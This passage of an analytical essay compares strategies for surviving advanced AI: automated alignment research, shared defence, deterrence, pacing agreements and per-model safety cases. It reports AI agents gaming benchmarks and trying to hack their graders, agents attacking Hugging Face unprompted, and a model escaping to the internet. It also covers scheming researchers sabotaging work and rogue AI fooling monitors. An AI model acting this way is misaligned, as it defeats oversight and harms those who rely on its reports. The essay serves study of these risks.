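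The standard also rises as the plan proceeds. Every agent in the series has to be safe, so the chance of a failure grows with each transition. Running many copies of one agent gives little protection, because the copies share the same weights and tend to share the same flaws. After the handover, the agents are more capable than their makers, so humans will catch few of their mistakes.

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with a lot of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years and committed a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes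 struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

The team lasted less than a year, so its end is weak evidence about whether AIs can do alignment research. It is better evidence that a company may not give the work the resources it promised. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the same line of research there.

### Keeping safety ahead of capability

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, as he says in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by whether humans alone could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He now thinks that was the wrong question, and asks instead whether humans can build an AI that safely does alignment research at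 or above the level of the top human experts. Following a 2022 proposal by Leike, he calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that start-ups build first.

Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is at least no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP, and would then have much faster help with the rest. If they could not, the MVP might still be within reach and might help them build the superintelligence. Both routes fail only if people cannot build even the MVP, or if no amount of expert research is enough. In that case, he thinks, humanity should either never build superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers first, much as MIRI now proposes.

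An MVP does not imply a handover, because people could keep supervising automated researchers much better than themselves and step in only when they saw a problem.

Speed matters to Carlsmith because more capable AI can be used both to build still more capable AI and to improve people's ability to handle advanced AI safely. Each of these uses creates a feedback loop. Carlsmith calls the effort to make the safety loop continually outpace or restrain the capability loop "AI for AI safety."

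In a toy model, Carlsmith compares the most powerful AI a developer has built, its capability frontier, with the most powerful AI it could build safely, its safety range. The frontier must stay within the range. Suppose the frontier starts at 10 and the range at 14, and each round of AI labour adds 4 to the frontier but only 2 to the range. After two rounds both are at 18, and after the third the frontier is at 22 and the range at 20, so the developer is no longer safe even though its safety research has improved throughout. To prevent this, the developer has to make safety research faster or skip a round of capability research, and it has to know where its frontier and range are.

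Carlsmith therefore wants progress on safety techniques, on measuring risk, and on restraint, meaning the willingness to pause AI development until it is safe to continue. AI labour could help with all three, for example by forecasting dangers or monitoring an agreement to pause.

He thinks the best point to pause AI development is a "sweet spot" where AIs are capable enough to be radically useful for safety but could not take over the world given the countermeasures in place. The plan depends on this sweet spot existing and on developers staying in it long enough to finish the safety work.

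### What automated researchers could do in 2026

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that retrained language models to reduce known safety failures with very little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a larger test on a problem chosen to resemble people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. In this problem, a small, weak model taught a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

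Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code, and the second-best made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the right answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic wrote that the result did not make its models "general-purpose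 alignment scientists", because it had deliberately picked a problem with one objective measure of success.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* extended the approach to ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model whose weights are public. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

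Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. A separate AI read each method's code to stop the agents from training on test questions or copying a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents awkward situations and another judges how the model behaves.

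For comparison, the team asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average across proposals, which further exaggerates the agents' lead. Their best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human one.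 Another result needs fewer qualifications, which is that 30 fresh runs, each starting from a human idea, did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. At least for problems with a clear score, the agents did not seem to need a researcher to choose it for them.

The check on general abilities was fairly loose. The models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the test could reliably detect only larger drops. By the report's own account, the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing was lost.

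One further experiment tested the step from Agent N to Agent N+1. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model to align, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, closed 72 per cent. This is the closest anyone in these studies came to bootstrapping, but the conditions were favourable. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

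Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same Opus 4.8 on questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when data no longer matches what a model was trained on. An agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI, further money for computing, and access to the open web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

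Both rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and settled for negative results. One agent had planned at least a day and a half of exploration and stopped after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The AI reviewer they consulted never accepted either paper across many rounds of revision, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

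Before seeing the results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 per cent. Nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, which did not happen.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software, and found nearly all the same failures. Opus 4.8 did well in August and badly here, so the task probably explains most of the difference. Agents are already useful when someone has written down what counts as success, but they are much weaker when deciding that is part of the research.

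OpenAI's own claim fits this division. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* gives the definition as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Anthropic agents also succeeded at well-defined tasks, and an intern works under supervision. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

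### Would a good enough researcher already be dangerous?

An argument similar to Yudkowsky's case that no weak pivotal act exists applies to using AI for alignment research. An AI that can work out how to align a superintelligence must understand a great deal about minds, training and deception. If it is misaligned, it could use that understanding against its makers, so they would need to solve alignment before the plan could start.

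Carlsmith answers that the first automated researcher only has to match the best human experts, who cannot take over the world. He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do expert alignment research. If so, there will probably be at least some period before a disaster when someone has a system that can do the research.

This shows that the ability to do the research arrives no later than the danger, but not how much earlier, and a sweet spot lasting three weeks would be of little use. Thousands of fast copies of an expert are also more dangerous than one expert. Better security and monitoring would lengthen the sweet spot, since Carlsmith defines it by what an AI could do against the countermeasures in place.

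The 2026 experiments support both sides. Opus 4.8 did useful work on known alignment failures while posing no threat of taking over, so AIs can help with that kind of research before they become dangerous. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and had poor scientific judgement. If breaking into computers depends more on engineering than on judgement, AIs could become dangerous before they become good at open-ended alignment research, contrary to what Carlsmith expects.

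An AI researcher that schemes is a separate danger, because even at a human level of ability it could sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers must either prevent scheming or find ways to get good research out of AIs that may be scheming. Scheming matters most in Agent 0, which helps to certify Agent 1, because a schemer that passes the first check could let others through.

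### Mistakes that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes, because people may be unable to tell that a piece of alignment research is wrong.

Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree about success, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and alignment depends on several of these. For example, researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to test it in harmless situations or study weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case.

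Combining the evidence is equally hard. Suppose ten studies each find that Agent 1 is safe, and each would wrongly clear a scheming model 30 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a schemer would pass all ten about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the scheming, a schemer would pass about one time in twenty. The estimate that assumes independence would then be too low by a factor of thousands, even if every study were carefully done and its own uncertainty accurately reported.

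Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led the field to abandon the idea. That error was tolerable because it killed nobody, but in alignment, developers might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing the AI.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train AIs on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people do not notice. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Christiano about genies that seek approval. AIs also make mistakes no colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that lets the model under test recognize that it is being tested. Agents produce more than people can read, and their later arguments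 may be beyond human understanding.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact report in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that each of their automated runs produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and that people who read it often formed false impressions.

One reply to this objection is that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, they could not have solved the problem on their own either. Carlsmith raises this point but sees its limits. People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague was trying to get a paper right, and that evidence is harder to get for an AI. He also concedes that alignment researchers already disagree about which existing human work is good.

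Carlsmith's main answer is to begin with work that people can check. He calls research empirical if experiments can test its claims, and thinks people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Conceptual research, such as a new account of what makes an agent dangerous, is more like philosophy, where people mostly have to think and argue, and often keep disagreeing. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP mainly requires empirical research. Agents that do empirical research well could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual research, for instance by testing whether a debate between two AIs helps a person spot a bad argument.

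Anthropic hopes for something similar from its weak-to-strong experiment. If agents found a way for weak supervisors to train strong models reliably in many fields, the company could use it to train the agents for research that nobody can score.

Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in both routes. If an agent is trained on tasks that people can mark, they need some way of knowing that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and existing methods do not show how to combine judgements that are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues present these as open problems and say that solving them would make automated alignment more likely to work.

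The experiments so far leave the dispute unsettled. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the human authors easily saw that the agents' papers were bad, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. But both papers were poor, so the study didn't show whether the reviewers could recognise a good paper, or one with a single fatal flaw. In the August study, Anthropic's monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

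Another danger is that handing research to AIs of nearly human ability might seem to go well at first and make people complacent, as *Preparing for Automated Alignment* points out. The easy problems come first, so success on them would be weak evidence that the AIs could solve the later ones.

### Capability research speeds up too

An agent that can run alignment experiments can also run other experiments. If it doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the safety range and the frontier both grow twice as fast, and the developer reaches the danger in half the time.

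Capability research may gain more from automation than alignment research does. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on possibly faulty human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable and try again. He thought capability research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, in which case more work on automated alignment could not remove the difference. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but that the failures that matter most may show up only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Progress on those failures could be slower than progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

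Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that AIs that cheat on tests or flatter their users also cause problems for capability researchers. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and the solutions should help alignment too. He admits that the solutions might come too late, after AI research has begun to accelerate sharply.

He has no clever answer if developers, even with an alignment MVP, don't give the work enough time, computing power and staff. He says that people simply have to put in the work and make the time, which again requires restraint. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when the company described its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called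 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A single company that slowed down would gain time for its own safety research, but its rivals would keep advancing, and any of them could build a system more capable than it knew how to make safe.

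## Shared defence, deterrence and international limits

In a pivotal act, one project would have dealt with rival developers by force. People who reject this have proposed other ways through the acute risk period. Many institutions could build defences that keep a dangerous AI from doing much harm, rival states could threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far, or governments could agree on limits.

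### Shared defence

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch argues that many institutions can together make a change large enough to put the world on a safer path. He calls such a change a pivotal outcome, whoever makes it, and calls the shared work of many institutions a pivotal process. For example, his "AI immune system" includes a hardened internet and pulse devices for disabling rogue hardware. It would come from a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them and each state installed them on its own territory. A single institution imposing the system would be carrying out a pivotal act.

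Critch thinks the process is safer because the changes would come piecemeal. He also thinks it is easier because nobody would seem about to remake the world alone, but he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

In this scheme, AIs would help find and repair flaws in an enormous amount of software, and something would have to recognise a rogue AI running on somebody's computer, but no AI would have to overpower anyone. Yudkowsky asked whether Critch's "way more secure" internet meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite the world's software until it was provably unhackable, even by Rowhammer. That attack corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

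The commenter who had doubted the pulse devices thought this exaggerated how hard the job was. Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software, can run his own code on the machine, and has minutes or days undisturbed. Engineers can already build computers that don't allow these conditions, such as those in satellites, and they don't need superhuman AI to design them. Nobody can alter the code on these computers, they accept very few inputs, and several copies compare results so that an error in one does no harm.

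Another participant replied that a monitor for rogue AI could not be such a simple machine. It would have to process a lot of information from untrusted computers, and its operators would keep updating it, so a good enough hacker could probably take it over. A rogue AI might not need to tamper with the pulse devices. It could move to shielded computers, send back a false signal that the devices had fired, or keep the monitor quiet for the short time in which someone could still stop it.

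Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse to take part is harder to answer. A rogue AI would most obviously run in a country that lets nobody monitor its computers, whether or not the government wants it there. Other countries could strengthen their own networks without that country's consent, but they could not switch off its hardware without attacking it. The scheme therefore stays peaceful only if the other countries' defences at home are enough to protect them.

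### How much is a head start worth?

Steven Byrnes, who took MIRI's side against Dai, asked in the title of a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* The hopeful answer is that careful developers will have powerful AI first and can use it to strengthen the world's defences before careless or hostile people have anything comparable.

A head start helps most with work that can be finished, such as repairing a flaw in a program. Once the flaw is repaired, no later attacker can use it, however clever. But the defender has to find nearly all the flaws, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose the software that runs a country's hospitals has 1,000 serious flaws, and the defenders' AI finds all but ten. If a weaker AI has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of those ten, the attacker will find at least one about 65 per cent of the time. That estimate is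 probably too high, because a weaker AI will mostly find the easy flaws, which the defenders have already repaired. On the other hand, it leaves out the months that hospitals take to install repairs, which would raise the risk.

Epoch AI puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at four months, which gives a rough idea of how long the head start might be. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to replace the encryption in the world's devices or build vaccine factories.

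In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, the attack takes an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anthropic used its lead well by finding the weakness before an enemy did and disclosing it. Had the attack been practical, defenders would still have had to replace the standards before someone with a similar model found the same attack.

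The hopeful answer also assumes that the most advanced AIs are on the defenders' side. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage. But defenders have no head start when the attacker is the newest model, and a shared defence would give such models deep access to power grids and banks.

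### Deterrence

Deterrence requires much less goodwill. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, start with the history of nuclear weapons. One country's hope of a nuclear monopoly gave way to a standoff in which each side could destroy the other. The three expect something similar with AI and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

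A state that races towards superintelligence may lose control of the AI, which could kill its rivals along with everyone else, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this response gains little by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would typically end in extreme escalation.

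Critch had warned that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would frighten everyone else into taking more risks. Under MAIM, the same fear deters such plans, because a project that meant to destroy its rivals' GPUs would expect them to destroy its own first.

States could threaten sabotage with hardly any AI, since they already have spies, hackers and missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder from cyberattacks and model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) up to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone may be enough to make states police themselves, and the world could end up in this standoff by default, without any formal agreement. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

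*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, because states that deter each other also slow each other down. But the paper warns that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If missiles were the only option left, the situation would be dangerously unstable, since a state that saw its rival pulling ahead would have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

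The trigger is also hard to recognise, because a bid for superintelligence looks much like an ordinary training run, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. The American lead over Chinese models already varies by months, so if it grew from seven months to ten, Beijing could not tell whether this was a bid for monopoly or ordinary progress. If Beijing waits for proof, it may be too late to respond, but if it acts without proof, it may bomb a data centre that was only training a better chatbot.

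A standoff also does not end the acute risk period. One with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have about a 45 per cent chance of breaking down within thirty years. States can also deter only what another state chooses to do. The threat would not stop a company from building a misaligned AI by accident, in a project that looked harmless to everyone. Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

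### A halt or a slower pace

MIRI wants an international agreement to halt new large training runs everywhere, indefinitely. Governments would have to track the chips and data centres that such runs need and act against anyone who cheated. The agreement would not require any AI to do anything. It would fail if a country with enough chips refused to join, or if training a dangerous model came to take so little computing power that it could be hidden. If politicians won't go that far, MIRI proposes that they at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must.

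In July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced models asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

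The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. Someone who doubts the first claim could still want the option as insurance. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* argues against waiting because it forecasts that a president will have to make the critical decisions quickly, with whatever tools exist, and without a multi-year process beforehand to build a bureaucracy that understands the risk.

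Amodei went further in September and called for a slower pace now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In his view, current models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong, and an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

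His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

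In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He and MIRI disagree about speed and also about why time is needed. MIRI thinks today's researchers are nowhere near a solution, while Amodei wants to give them time to finish one.

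He now proposes that Congress require, among other things, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. If a generation takes six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by up to half, though by less in practice because the company could keep working with its older models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed the same day to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new threshold.

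### Do limits only bind the careful?

An old objection to slowing AI is that the careful developers slow down first. Companies that take the risk of extinction seriously will obey a limit or even volunteer for one, while those that think the danger is a fantasy will carry on, or insist that a rule about AGI doesn't apply to them because they only build tools. The lead then passes to the people least likely to use it well. Some opponents add that chips and better algorithms would pile up during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

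Evidence from 2026 supports the objection where limits are voluntary. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet, and said the pause hurt it competitively. It has since called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out. Amodei replies that only a law can make everyone comply, and suggests giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, which would answer the objection within one country.

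David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and the makers of small custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that the company proposing to set the pace is winning and preparing to go public. His complaint is a good reason to distrust the voluntary steps, but it doesn't count against a law that someone else writes and enforces.

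There is no such law between countries, so an agreement has to suit each of them. Suppose two rivals each have 100 to lose, and building a powerful AI costs 20. If only one builds it, that country takes everything the other has, and if both build it, neither gains on the other. If either builds it, there is a chance *p* that the AI destroys them both. When the rival holds back, building is worth 80 − 200*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 40 per cent. When the rival builds, holding back loses 100 for certain, so building is better as long as *p* is below 80 per cent.

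If both governments put the danger below 40 per cent, each will build whatever the other does, and a treaty will need inspectors and penalties to survive. Above 80 per cent, neither will build. In between, each wants to do whatever the other does, so trust may be enough to sustain a treaty. These numbers are invented. If a government considers extinction far worse than conquest, the 40 per cent threshold would fall but the 80 per cent one would not, because in this model a country whose rival is building faces the same risk of extinction whether or not it builds too. In any version, though, much depends on how great each government believes the danger is, and persuading governments of the danger may do as much for an agreement as designing the inspections.

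### Washington and Beijing

Neither government appears to believe the danger is that large. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September (Berkowitz, Axios, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Two days later Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

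Beijing objected for a different reason. Amodei wants China's cooperation, but he also wants to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that democracies stay ahead. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". His two aims conflict, because although a lead lets democracies slow down without falling behind, China has little reason to help make its own disadvantage permanent.

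The two governments nevertheless agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

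After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". At the summit, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

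A warning channel would help if an AI escaped, and it could reduce the kind of misunderstanding that makes deterrence dangerous, but it would not impose any limits. An agreement that did would also have to let each side check that the other is complying, and the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) cautions that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a building far more easily than they can determine what a model trained on them can do.

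### Trading technical ability for political ability

The reader who described this trade to Critch imagined someone in a basement who could align a superintelligence and would need no allies. Shared defence still requires very good AI to find flaws, but it also requires enough cooperation to leave few places where a rogue AI can run unwatched. Deterrence requires much less of AI, but governments have to judge each other correctly under pressure for decades. A halt would depend almost entirely on governments, with no help needed from AI.

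Amodei's plan for a slower pace falls between the others, and it is the only one in which political agreement directly helps technical progress. Each month of agreement gives alignment researchers another month before the next jump in capability. They still have to succeed at the same work, but with less time pressure.

The two kinds of ability also differ in how long they last. An alignment method that works can keep working as long as people build the same sort of AI, and other developers can copy it. An agreement has to survive each change of government, and if it lapses, developers who relied on it will need the technical ability it had let them do without.

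### When no single AI is to blame

All these plans are meant to stop some actor, whether a rogue AI, a reckless state or a careless company. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out and there is no particular actor to stop.

In the main story, which he calls the Production Web, several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can, and after some years they run mines, building firms and robot factories with hardly any human workers. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that consumers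 have been harmed. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals do not include human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up. Governments do demand better reports in that version, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose their importance.

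Critch calls a process that carries on regardless of who does each part a robust agent-agnostic process. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce more, and closing one company would only leave room for another. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one friend to leave it, and Critch thinks people may likewise find it easier to change the rules of competition than to fix the companies one by one. He would still want every AI to have strong preferences against pushing people aside.

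The story assumes that people fail for years to act together on a danger many of them can see. That is a large assumption, though people have failed in this way with other slow dangers. The plans for the acute risk period would do little to help them. The companies attack nobody, so a shared defence has nothing to repel, and no state makes the bid for monopoly that would provoke sabotage. A government could test each new version of the management software before its release and find that it did its job well and harmed no one.

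## Judging each model on its own: capability thresholds and safety cases

The leading developers now also decide what is safe enough by testing one version at a time. They ask whether this model, with these safeguards and in this use, poses an acceptable risk. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

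### From a test to a release

Suppose a company has trained a model that knows a lot of biology. Its staff first try to find the limit of what the model can do, since a patient user may get much more out of it than a casual one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers typically run such tests during training, before release and afterwards.

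The staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will need stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold is the ability to do the work of one of the world's few hundred top specialists for a well-funded team developing a new weapon. Once a model crosses the lower threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests.

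Someone then has to argue that the safeguards are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. The context matters because a model may be safe enough for vetted scientists but not for the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves developers to decide what is acceptable.

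Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates the models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, according to *All the lab’s AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a safety case of this kind. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about will do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment running through a whole model is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this last claim with experience from earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the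 current models, and tests of their behaviour. Based on any one of these alone, it rates such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The conclusion is therefore stronger than any one of its four supports. That is legitimate if the four are largely independent, but Bowkis and colleagues' warning about studies that share a mistaken assumption applies here too. Anthropic lists ways its argument could fail, for example if the models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly with scale.

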